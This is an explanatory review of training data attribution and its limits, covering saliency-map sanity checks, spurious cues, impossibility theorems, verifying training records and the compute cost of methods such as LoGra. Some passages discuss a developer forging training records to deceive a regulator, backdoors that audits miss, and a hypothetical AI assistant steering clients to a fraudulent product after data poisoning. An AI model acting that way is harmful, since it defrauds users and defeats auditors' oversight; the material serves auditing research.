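The researchers first estimated how well an ideal judge could do if they knew from past cases how often each combination of features went with each model. Three features would have given this judge all but about 4% of the total possible gain, so those features clearly carried a trace of the training data.

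Qwen made little use of it. Its accuracy didn't improve with one or two features, and rose by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points with three, four and five. The descriptions may have lost much of what the features contained. The question may also have been a problem, since it asked whether the model was "toxic/harmful", and a model trained on toxic comments can still write a harmless sentence. People might do better or worse than Qwen.

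Even the ideal judge could only choose between two models and could not identify a single toxic comment in the training data. It also had many earlier cases labelled with the right answer, which an auditor with one unfamiliar model would not have.

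## What can these traces not identify?

Some failures of tracing have a simple fix, such as the change to the loss function that Yu and colleagues proposed. Others would remain even with perfect software, because two different training histories can leave the same evidence in a model. An auditor needs to know which kind of failure she has, since better methods will help only with the first.

### Heat-maps that barely depend on training

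A heat-map can show what a network learned only if a network that had learned something else would produce a different heat-map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of methods that draw heat-maps over a network's input. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down, and compares the heat-maps along the way. The second shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of those images right. This network has memorised the labels and can only guess on new images. If a method draws the same map for it as for a network trained on the correct labels, the map doesn't explain how the network connects images with labels.

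Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. In the test with random labels, its maps still covered most of the digit. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data.

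With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of the network. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar when they ignored the signs of the scores, but when they included the signs, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost immediately.

A picture with six pixels shows why. Four pixels are black (0) and two are white (1), and the baseline is black. Suppose the average gradients for the two white pixels are 3 and −1 in the trained network, and −2 and 1 in a random one. Integrated gradients multiplies these by the pixels' distance from the baseline:

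| Network | Scores of the black pixels | Scores of the white pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| Random | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2, 1 |

A map that shows only the size of the scores marks the same two pixels in the same order for each network, although the networks differ in which pixel raises the output. Most of what we see in such a map comes from the picture itself.

Adebayo and colleagues note that a common version of relevance propagation is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input, at least in ReLU networks without bias terms. SpRAy groups the maps this method produces, so its groups might only reflect which photographs look alike. That can't fully explain the horse results, though, because the raw photographs didn't fall into the same groups.

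The label test is also less decisive than it looks. A network that has memorised digits with shuffled labels still has to tell the images apart, and because the background is blank, it can only use the digit to do so. A map that marks the digit could therefore be right for both this network and one trained on the correct labels.

Researchers still use these tests, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both to models that locate objects in a picture. People sometimes read too much into a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its own maps changed greatly when the weights were randomized, and takes this as a sign that the marked regions are what the model sees. But a method that scrambled the pixels in a way that depended on the weights would also pass. The tests can still rule out a bad method, so failing them is a limit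 of particular methods, which we can avoid by choosing others.

### Cues that nobody suspects

The horse researchers confirmed their suspicion about the source tag by editing it out. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether an explanation would alert someone who had no suspicion to begin with. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class only.

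To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes and counted how often the model switched to the cue's class. They called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

They then gave images with the tag to both kinds of model and compared the heat-maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical images. They count 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

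| Method | Hands, spurious model | Hands, normal model | Dogs, spurious model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients for several noisy copies of the image.)

For the dog images, the maps matched the tag about as well when the model didn't use it as when the model depended on it, so a bright patch on a tag is weak evidence that the model uses the tag. Guided backpropagation got the highest scores in every column, which makes sense if it mostly marks edges, since a printed tag has many of them. With the blurred background, all the methods did poorly even though the researchers knew where to look.

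A spurious cue is harder to identify when the available images don't contain it. On such images, maps from spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 with the other methods. The lower figures mean that the maps differed, but an engineer with only one model has nothing to compare it with and can't tell from an unusual map that a tag is the cause.

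The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The participants looked at explanations of a dog classifier and rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had received a warning about possible spurious cues. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
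|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model that relied on a spurious signal. TCAV measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user defines, so it can test for tags only if the user thinks to define them as a concept. The people who saw influential training images gave every model a 3, whether it was good or bad.

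Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked without a warning. This is slightly harsh, because people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, while people who saw no explanation rated the two models the same. But nobody would withdraw a hospital's model over a rating of 3.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the cue is unknown, and its full title suggests that some of them may be effective. SpRAy found the strips of sky around the aeroplanes although nobody had suspected them. So the difficulty of finding unknown cues is mostly a limit of present methods and the people who use them. But no heat-map can mark a tag on an image that doesn't have one. Maps drawn on the training images got around this for the sheep with red squares, though the researchers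 had planted those squares themselves.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorems apply to methods that are complete (the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear (the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores). Both integrated gradients and SHAP, which applies Shapley values to the features of an input, have these properties. The models must also come from a "moderately rich" class, a condition that neural networks easily satisfy.

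We can see the problem in a model with one input, where completeness alone determines the score. Suppose two models predict the chance of repayment from income:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 40% | 40% |
| £25,000 | 65% | 80% |
| £30,000 | 70% | 70% |
| £31,000 | 71% | 68% |

An applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline is an income of zero. Completeness gives her income a score of 30 points in both models. Earning a little more would help her under model A and hurt her under model B, so if she doesn't know which model the bank uses, she can't tell from the score whether to earn more. Running the bank's model again with an income of £31,000 would show whether it helps. Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude that once someone has defined the question, simply running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods.

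This is a limit of principle, but it is narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests, because the theorems show that the methods *can* fail, not that they usually do. If the bank used only straight-line formulas, model B couldn't exist, and a positive score would reliably mean that more income helps. A plain gradient at £30,000 would also distinguish the two models, but it isn't complete.

The results cover two relevant tasks, identifying spurious features and advising people on how to get a better decision. But they concern scores for the parts of an input, so we can't simply apply them to scores for training examples.

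### Different data, same model

The mean of 2, 4, 4 and 10 is 5, and so is the mean of 1 and 9. Someone who has only the 5 can't tell which numbers it came from. A neural network's parameters hold far more information than a single mean, but different datasets might still produce the same parameters.

This matters when a developer wants to hide what it trained on. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) imagine a company that wants to deceive a regulator about its training dataset. The crudest method is to claim that training started from the finished parameters. More subtly, the company could choose a starting point close to those parameters, construct examples whose gradients push the model towards them, or order genuine examples to have the same effect. Earlier researchers had forged training records for small neural networks.

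An auditor needs what Choi and colleagues call "uniqueness", which means that the company cannot find a second dataset that would lead to the same parameters under the agreed training procedure. Nobody can establish this from the parameters alone, even in principle, but constraining the training run beforehand can help.

Their proposal relies on a hash, a short code that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. The company has to calculate the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data from the dataset's hash. If it later swaps in different data, those parameters and the order change, so it can't tailor the false data to a run that has already happened. The researchers don't claim to have proved that this is secure.

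### What a training record can show

Under this scheme, the company hands over a "training transcript" with the data, code, settings and checkpoints. The auditor can retrain the model from one checkpoint to the next and check whether the result is close to the company's. It won't match exactly, because small differences in how hardware calculates lead to different parameters on every run.

Retraining every part would cost as much as the original run, so there is also a cheaper test. For an example $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, it calculates

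$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d.$$

One way to check a record of a model's training data is to measure how much better the model does on a listed example than on examples it never saw. In experiments with GPT-2 and other language models of up to a billion parameters, this advantage was highest on average at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the example, and then faded. A false record wouldn't show this pattern. Checking 1% of the examples adds about 1.3% to the computation used for training.

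The tests exposed records that joined two different runs, and records that listed more data than the company had used. Secret additions are harder to catch, because the auditor can't calculate the loss on text she has never seen. Retraining the affected part of the run did reveal an extra 5% of computer code, or an extra 50% of ordinary web text. But a modest amount added in a few places would go undetected, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations or a planted backdoor, which are two of the main reasons to ask what a model was trained on.

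Even a perfect record only shows which data went into training. It could prove that the bank's model had trained on the branch office's four loans, but not that they raised anybody's prediction. The memorisation test measures an effect only on the model's loss for the example itself. Attribution estimates effects on other outputs, but assumes that the list of training data is correct.

### Effects smaller than the noise

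Now suppose that the auditor trusts the record and can retrain the model as often as she likes. A small effect may still not stand out. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes the output of a model trained on data $S$ as

$$f(S, \xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S, \xi),$$

where $\xi$ stands for the random choices in a run, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data. $F(S)$ is the average output over all such choices, and $\varepsilon$ is how far one run departs from it. If we train one model with a document and one without it, the difference between their outputs contains two random errors as well as the document's effect.

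Suppose the random choices alone give a prediction a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If we average $n$ runs with the document and $n$ runs without it, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ points. An effect of $\delta$ points is twice as large as this error when $n = 8/\delta^2$:

| True effect | Training runs needed on each side |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 32 |
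| 0.1 points | 800 |
| 0.01 points | 80,000 |

A single document among millions could easily belong in the last row. Testing more outputs of the same models helps less than we might hope, because outputs from one run share its random choices, so their errors are related.

*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that the true effect of a training example varies with the initial parameters and the composition of the batches (the groups of examples used in each step). It recommends treating a score as a range of possible values and checking how wide the range is before trusting the score. Some methods also use random approximations to save computation, which adds random error to the scores, so researchers often calculate them several times and take the average.

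Whether this is a limit in principle depends on the auditor's question. If she wants to know how a document affects models trained in a certain way on average, enough runs would reveal any effect, and the obstacle is the compute they require. If she wants to know how it affected one particular model, she can repeat that model's training run with the same random choices, as Deng and colleagues did for a single step. But the answer applies only to that run, because the same document might have pushed the output the other way if the initial parameters had been different.

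### Models and data out of reach

So far the auditor has had both the model and its training data, but outsiders often have neither. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) considers an outsider who has the training data but can't see inside the model. The outsider could train a substitute model on the same data and trace that instead.

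To see how well this works, the researchers calculated scores on various substitutes with TRAK. They also trained the real model on 50 random subsets of the data. For each subset, they added up the scores of its members to predict the real model's output, and then compared the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets. (The usual name for this correlation is the linear datamodeling score.)

| Real model | Substitute | Size relative to the real model | Correlation |
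|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 (images) | ResNet-9 | 1 | 0.32 |
| | Narrower ResNet-9 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | Tiny ResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| | Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.14 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| | Logistic regression | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same, 6 layers | 1 | 0.46 |
| | Same, 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| | Same, 9 layers | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 (text) | GPT-2 | 1 | 0.17 |
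| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| | GPT-2 design, 3 million parameters | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Even a much smaller substitute model recovers most of what the real design would have given, if its design is similar. The researchers conclude that knowing the family of the architecture is enough, but the result for ResNet-18 makes this doubtful. An outsider who knew only that the real model was a ResNet could have picked ResNet-18 as the substitute, and it did worse than a plain convolutional network.

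Training the substitute to imitate the real model's outputs, a technique called distillation, brought the two models' outputs closer together but hardly changed the results. Two models can evidently produce similar outputs while depending on the training data in different ways. There was also little to recover, since the correlation was only 0.17 even with GPT-2 itself as the substitute.

The researchers also traced training data with a GPT-2 that had not yet trained on the data in question. Its scores did slightly better than the trained model's, with a correlation of 0.18 against 0.16. This saves computation, as they point out, but it also resembles the randomisation tests for heat-maps. If a model that has never seen the data gives equally good scores, the scores depend little on anything the data left in the trained model. They are still meaningful as predictions of the effects of training.

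If the investigator doesn't have the training data, a substitute won't help. Zhang and colleagues leave this case out, because attribution means scoring training examples and there would be none to score. If she has only part of the data, the results can mislead her, because a ranking always has a top entry. If the branch office's loans are missing from the auditor's copy, other loans will come first, and she won't be able to tell from the ranking that anything is missing. Even a perfect attribution method would have this limit. She could still test whether a particular document was in the training data, which is called membership inference, but only if she already has the document. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, but these are too coarse for attribution or membership inference.

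The people who first notice that a model has caused harm often don't have access to the evidence that best explains it. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine a financial firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs and the prompts, the company that made the model has the parameters and the training data, and the regulator sees only inputs and outputs. If poisoned training data was the cause, only the model's maker can find it directly. The maker may also have updated the model by the time anyone investigates, so Dehghantanha and Homayoun want a verifiable record of which version produced each output.

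In their example, the maker's attribution supports a "high confidence" finding. This seems optimistic given how attribution methods have done on language models with known answers. It also sits uneasily with their own advice to treat attribution as an indicator rather than automatic proof of a cause.

### Why the data was there

Suppose the auditor finds that duplicate records made a model favour one branch office. An employee may have copied the records to help a friend, or a script may have run twice. The data, the model and every trace calculated from them would be identical in both cases, so no method that uses only these can determine why the records were duplicated.

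In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) draw a similar conclusion from how developers train models. Training still consists largely of trying different settings and keeping what does best, so a developer may choose a setting without knowing what else it will do to the model. An investigator can therefore rarely tell from the model's behaviour whether someone introduced a property deliberately or it emerged by accident. They add that nobody has yet evaluated explainable AI methods as forensic evidence. Most need valid inputs, which an investigation may not have, and the uncertainty of their results is unknown, which makes them hard to defend in court.

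Traces can still provide circumstantial evidence. Thousands of images with the same yellow square and the same wrong label are hard to explain as an accident. But an attacker can plant evidence against someone else, such as the "false flag" inputs that Shan and colleagues warn about.

A truthful explanation can also hide a motive. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out that one prediction can have several explanations. In their example, a bank correctly tells a woman it has rejected for a loan that she would have got it with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller request. The model would also have approved the same application from a man, but the bank chooses not to tell her that.

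Staeves and colleagues recommend starting with ordinary documents such as policies, audit results and version histories, and examining the model itself only as a last resort. Their example is the US investigation of a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian. Of the 30 pieces of AI-related evidence they list from the public file, 26 were policies, technical descriptions, audits or monitoring records. The other four were the car's sensor data and the outputs of its software. Investigators determined what the company and the safety driver were each responsible for, even though none of the listed evidence was a trained model or its training data.

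## How much storage and computing does tracing take?

Tracing a path through a model's workings requires only the model and one input, but training data attribution requires a calculation for every training example. A language model can have billions of them. The developer may also have to save checkpoints or logs during training, and someone may have to process the whole training set once afterwards. Each question about an output then takes more computing.

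### The cost of a path

Suppose the bank's model takes 50 milliseconds to score an application. Backpropagation, the usual way to calculate a gradient, takes a number of operations proportional to the number in a single run of the model, as Gunn notes in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026). In practice the backward pass takes roughly twice as long as the forward one, so a simple heat-map adds about 100 milliseconds. The backward pass also needs more memory, because the software has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass or calculate them again.

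The integrated gradients method computes a gradient at each of 20 to 300 points, which takes 3 to 45 seconds if the software handles one point at a time. Attribution graphs need a transcoder, but researchers train it once and reuse it for every prompt.

Some path methods take much more computing. Calculating an exact Shapley value for each of the 20 fields on the form would mean running the model on all $2^{20}$ combinations of fields. That is about a million runs, or 15 hours for one applicant, so software usually samples some of the combinations.

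### Sixteen petabytes of gradients

A gradient has one number for each parameter. At 2 bytes a number, a gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB, as much as the model itself. Gradients for a million training examples would take up 16 petabytes (16 million GB).

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, give a cloud storage price of about $0.03 per terabyte per hour, so keeping the 16 petabytes would cost $4.2 million a year. The alternative is to discard each gradient after use and recalculate it for the next batch of questions. But calculating gradients for the whole training set takes about as much computing as one epoch of training (a full pass through the data). Choe and colleagues say this often costs more than $1 million for a large language model.

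A third option is to shrink the gradients before storing them. If we keep only 4,096 numbers for each example, a million examples take up about 8 GB.

### How random projection works

Using 4,096 numbers in place of 8 billion works because most attribution methods only use gradients to calculate dot products, and random sums preserve these on average.

Take two tiny gradients, (2, 1) and (1, 3). Their dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. We can reduce each gradient to a single number by giving each position a random sign, the same for both gradients, and adding up:

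| Signs | First gradient | Second gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| +, − | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| −, + | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| −, − | −3 | −4 | 12 |

The products average 5, the correct value, although no single product is close to it. A real projection therefore calculates many such sums for each gradient and averages the products. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of sums. With 4,096 sums, it is about 1/64, or 0.016, in cosine similarity.

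That is accurate enough to find a passage whose gradient strongly resembles the output's. Weak matches are harder to find, because among a million passages with a true similarity of zero, about four would appear by chance to have a similarity of 0.07 or more, and they could outrank a passage whose true similarity is 0.05.

The projection itself can also take too much storage. Reducing a gradient from 8 billion numbers to about 4,000 requires a table of random numbers with an entry for every pair of original and reduced numbers, which Choe and colleagues put at 128 TB. TRAK and similar methods must therefore keep fewer numbers per gradient, which makes their scores less accurate.

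### LoGra

Choe and colleagues avoid the huge table with a method called LoGra, short for low-rank gradient projection. It uses the fact that the gradient of a layer's weights is a sum of simple products. If $a_t$ holds the activations that enter the layer at token $t$, and $g_t$ holds the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there, then the layer's gradient is

$$G = \sum_t g_t\, a_t^\top.$$

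LoGra shrinks the two factors before multiplying them:

$$P_o\, G\, P_i^\top = \sum_t (P_o\, g_t)(P_i\, a_t)^\top.$$

Here $P_i$ and $P_o$ are small tables that the software can fill with random numbers. Suppose a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so its gradient has 16.8 million numbers. If we shrink each factor to 64 numbers, the product has 64 × 64 = 4,096. An ordinary projection to that size would need 69 billion random numbers for this one layer, while LoGra needs about 524,000. The software never has to build the full gradient. For the whole 8-billion-parameter model, the tables take about 1 GB instead of 128 TB.

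The researchers tested LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, using a billion tokens of web text and one A100 data-centre graphics processor (GPU). They compared it with EK-FAC, the only other method they could run at this size. The last row uses their GPU price of about $4 an hour.

| | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| Comparisons per second, 4 questions at once | 12.2 | 1,600 |
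| Comparisons per second, 256 questions at once | – | 79,004 |
| Time for 256 questions | 11,300 hours | 1.75 hours |
| Cost of 256 questions | $45,200 | $7 |

LoGra also takes about 59 hours, and costs $237, to calculate and store the shrunken gradients. After that, it only reads them from disk and compares them, while EK-FAC has to recalculate the training gradients for every batch of questions. Storing 3.5 TB costs about $76 a month.

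LoGra's headline speed-up of 6,500 times over EK-FAC depends on processing 256 questions together. With four questions at once, it is 131 times as fast. LoGra takes about 80 minutes to process four questions and about 105 to process 256, because it spends most of that time reading the stored gradients, which it does only once per batch.

The 3.5 TB is also far more than the 8 GB we calculated for a million examples. The reported speeds imply about 1.9 million training sequences, so each takes up roughly 1.8 MB, or 900,000 numbers. Each takes this much space because LoGra shrinks each layer's gradient separately and the model has a few hundred layers. The stored version is still almost 9,000 times smaller than a full gradient.

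LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC and clearly more accurate than TRAK and plain gradient comparison on three models small enough for the researchers to retrain up to 1,800 times. They couldn't do this for Llama, so they only checked whether the top passages resembled its outputs. Many did; for an answer about a product for manipulating dreams, the top passage was an article about inducing lucid dreams. But the searched text was a random sample from a public web collection that the researchers assumed was mostly in Llama's training data. The accuracy measurements therefore come from much smaller models than the 8-billion-parameter model used to measure speed.

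A billion tokens is also a small part of Llama's training data, which Choe and colleagues put at 15 trillion tokens. If storage and costs grew in proportion, the stored gradients would fill 52 petabytes and cost nearly $14 million a year to keep. Preparation would cost $3.5 million, and each question in a batch of 256 would cost about $400. A company that can train such a model could probably afford this, but most outside auditors could not.

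Answering questions about a known cluster takes almost no extra storage or computing. The software can add up the members' stored vectors and compare the sum with the output's gradient, though this has the same weaknesses as adding up their scores. Computing Shapley values for clusters would require a new training run for each combination of clusters.

### Costs during training

LoGra works on a finished model, so its users don't need to plan for it before training. Methods that follow the training run do need planning, and TracIn, for example, needs checkpoints saved along the way. For our 8-billion-parameter model, these take up 16 GB each, or 160 GB for ten. That is fairly little storage, but TracIn also needs the training gradients at all ten checkpoints, which takes about ten times as much computing as LoGra's single pass. A method that follows AdamW exactly also needs the optimiser's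 two running averages for every parameter. Storing the parameters and both averages at 4 bytes per number makes each checkpoint 96 GB.

Training already calculates gradients, so a developer can save a compressed copy of each one as the model trains. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) does this, which avoids LoGra's extra pass over the training set. It uses about as much disk space as LoGra. After training, it works only with the compressed gradients, and this step needed 0.84 GB of GPU memory, compared with 63.6 GB for LoGra's pass.

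Using the gradients immediately takes more computing. In an experiment in *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored the examples in each batch against the task they wanted a model to learn, and dropped the lower-scoring half before updating the parameters. For a model with about a billion parameters, this lengthened each training step by 64%, from 89 to 146 milliseconds. The resulting model was better at the task than one trained on everything, so the extra time was worthwhile. But dropping examples changes the training, unlike a trace that only records it.

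### What newer software can do

Liu and colleagues' experiment used dattri-LLM, their software library for training data attribution. The library can save some space without approximation by storing the factors $a_t$ and $g_t$ instead of the full gradient and calculating exact dot products from them. For the layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the factors for a 128-token text contain about a million numbers in total, while the full gradient contains 16.8 million. For texts of more than 2,048 tokens, the full gradient takes up less space. Speed also depends on how many comparisons each gradient will be used for, so the library estimates the work for both methods at every layer and uses the one that needs less computation.

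The researchers measured its speed for Qwen models of different sizes on four H200 GPUs, each with 141 GB of memory. These are the results for EK-FAC with projection to 64 × 64 numbers per layer. The last column assumes that the speed they measured on 512 sequences of 512 tokens would stay the same for a much larger collection.

| Model size (parameters) | Training sequences per second | Time for a billion tokens |
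|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 337 | 1.6 hours |
| 7 billion | 84 | 6.5 hours |
| 32 billion | 16 | 34 hours |
| 110 billion | 5.6 | 97 hours |

On average, dattri-LLM was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library for each task. Its developers ran the comparison, and some of the competing libraries can't use projection, so those libraries had more to calculate. But dattri-LLM also ran 3.8 times as fast as LoGra's own software, on average, when both ran EK-FAC or K-FAC with the same projection and batch size.

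They also measured how projection affects accuracy. They trained three models on 512 short texts, then replayed the training 50 times, leaving out a different text each time. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's scores and the measured effects, then the time each method took to answer 64 questions on one B200, a newer GPU with 183 GB of memory.

| Method | GPT-2 (124 million) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo-3 (7 billion) |
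|---|---|---|---|
| Following AdamW, 10 × 512 numbers per layer | 0.68, 10 s | 0.53, 51 s | 0.44, 73 s |
| Following AdamW, 10 × 8,192 numbers per layer | 0.76, 28 s | 0.64, 103 s | 0.63, 170 s |
| Following AdamW, full gradients | 0.85, 1,137 s | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.70, 15 s | 0.42, 50 s | 0.30, 126 s |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.66, 17 s | 0.43, 447 s | 0.40, 3,444 s |
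| TrackStar | 0.52, 34 s | 0.33, 289 s | 0.37, 368 s |
| SOURCE | 0.77, 846 s | 0.28, 28,026 s | Out of disk space |

(The versions that follow AdamW keep random samples of the gradient's entries, instead of random sums. SOURCE is another method that follows the training run. It divides the run into segments and approximates what happens in each.)

Projection made EK-FAC 27 times as fast on the largest model but lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.30. On GPT-2, it didn't lower the correlation. Sampling the entries made the AdamW method 40 times as fast on GPT-2 but lowered its correlation from 0.85 to 0.76. But more computing doesn't always produce a higher correlation. SOURCE took almost eight hours on Qwen2.5 and had the lowest correlation of the methods tested on that model.

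All these times are for a training set of about 65,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of the models' original training data. The training runs lasted only 16 steps, so errors had little time to build up in the methods that follow AdamW.

*GraSS* also reduces storage and computing by skipping part of each gradient. An example's gradient is often sparse, meaning few of its entries matter much. The method drops most of the entries and then projects the rest, so the time and space it needs grow more slowly than the size of the gradient. Liu and colleagues include it as an option in dattri-LLM.

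### Faster answers from simpler models

Some methods save time by replacing part of the calculation with something simpler. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the layers of a trained network except the last, which it replaces with a support vector machine. A support vector machine is an older kind of classifier that puts the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

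Suppose that four training examples have activations of −3, −1, 1 and 4, and that the first two belong to one class and the last two to the other. The boundary goes halfway between −1 and 1, at 0. Removing the −3 or the 4 wouldn't move it, so these examples get a score of exactly zero. The other two are called support vectors, and only they can have an effect. For a new case $x$, the score of a training example $x_i$ of the class in question has the form

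$$\lambda_i\, f(x_i)^\top f(x),$$

where $f$ gives the activations just before the last layer and $\lambda_i$ is a weight that the software finds when it fits the classifier. It is zero for every example that isn't a support vector. Examples of other classes get scores of the same form with a minus sign.

This method needs very little storage and computing. ResNet-18, one of the networks Yolcu and colleagues used, has about 11 million parameters but only 512 activations before the last layer. For 50,000 training images, at 4 bytes a number, the activations take up about 100 MB, while the gradients would take up about 2.2 TB. They report that their method needs considerably less computing than the others they tested, and note that explaining a single output with influence functions can take hours.

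The scores are exact for the new last layer, but they treat all the earlier layers as fixed. If a training image helped the network learn to recognise fur in an early layer, the scores would not include that contribution. Recounting the loans in a leaf had the same problem. Choe and colleagues cite earlier findings that the influence on a few layers doesn't capture an example's whole influence. In Yolcu and colleagues' own tests, the method did about as well as the alternatives at tasks such as finding wrong labels, but they had also restricted influence functions to the last layer because the full calculation was too slow.

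*Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* speeds up tracing for image generators in another way. It trains a system to give each image a list of numbers, with similar lists for images that a slow method based on unlearning would connect. A search through these lists then finds influential training images in a few seconds, 2,500 to 400,000 times as fast as existing methods. The slow method still has to run beforehand to supply training examples, so part of the computing moves from each question to the preparation.

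### Sketching a training run

All these methods save work by accepting an error that nobody can bound in advance. Gunn describes a scheme for predicting what a model's output would have been if a chosen set of examples had been left out of training. The user can make the scheme's error as small as they like, and can calculate how much storage and computing that takes.

The mean of 2, 4, 4 and 10 shows the idea. If we reduce the weight of the 10 by a fraction $w$, the mean becomes

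$$\frac{20 - 10w}{4 - w} = 5 - 1.25w - 0.3125w^2 - 0.078w^3 - \ldots$$

Setting $w = 1$ removes the 10 completely. The first two terms give 3.75, which is the influence function's estimate. Adding a third term gives 3.44, and a fourth gives 3.36, close to the true value of 3.33. Each term is a quarter the size of the one before, so a few terms give a close estimate.

With many examples, the higher terms involve combinations of examples, and there are far too many to store. For a million examples, the squared term alone has a trillion coefficients. Gunn stores random summaries, called sketches, instead:

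1. Give every training example a random complex number $\psi_i$ (a number with a real and an imaginary part).
2. Train the model with the weight of each example reduced by $z\psi_i$, where $z$ is an unspecified variable. Each parameter then comes out as a polynomial in $z$, cut off after the power $s$.
3. Repeat this $k$ times with new random numbers, and store the results.
4. To predict the effect of a deletion, run the model on all $k$ results, weight them with the random numbers of the deleted examples, and average. (The full method takes the median of several averages, which limits the damage from unusually bad draws.)

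Only the last step uses the output being traced or the deleted examples, so researchers can use the same stored sketches to answer questions nobody had thought of during training.

The computing needed for training and prediction and the storage needed each grow by a factor of order $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring smaller factors, where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the error and $\delta$ is the chance that a prediction misses its target. The proof uses $s = \log_4(2/\varepsilon)$, $m = 8\ln(2s/\delta)$ and $k = 16m/\varepsilon^2$, where $m$ is the number of averages.

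For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, rounding up gives $s = 3$, $m = 52$ and $k = 83{,}200$. The developer would have to train the model 83,200 times, and each run would take several times as much computing as usual because of the polynomials. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the stored results would fill about 8 petabytes. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 would multiply the computing and storage by roughly 100.

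At these settings, retraining takes less computing for anyone testing fewer than 83,200 different deletions. The result is valuable because the computing required doesn't depend on the number of possible deletions, and because more computing reliably improves accuracy. The settings come from a worst-case proof, so a practical version might need far fewer runs.

The guarantee assumes that the later terms of the series shrink quickly enough, as they did for the mean. Gunn calls this assumption stability. The error is at most $\varepsilon$ times a number that grows as the output becomes more sensitive to changes in the data, and nobody knows how large that number is for a big model. Gunn tested the assumption on microgpt, a tiny language model that learns to generate names, after making small changes to its design and optimiser. The terms shrank very quickly. With $k = 500$, the scheme predicted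 how the model's loss on "max" would change without the 18 training names that contained an "x". Its prediction was more accurate when it included the squared and cubed terms. Gunn did not examine how stability changes with the size of the model or its training set.

### Who pays, and who waits?

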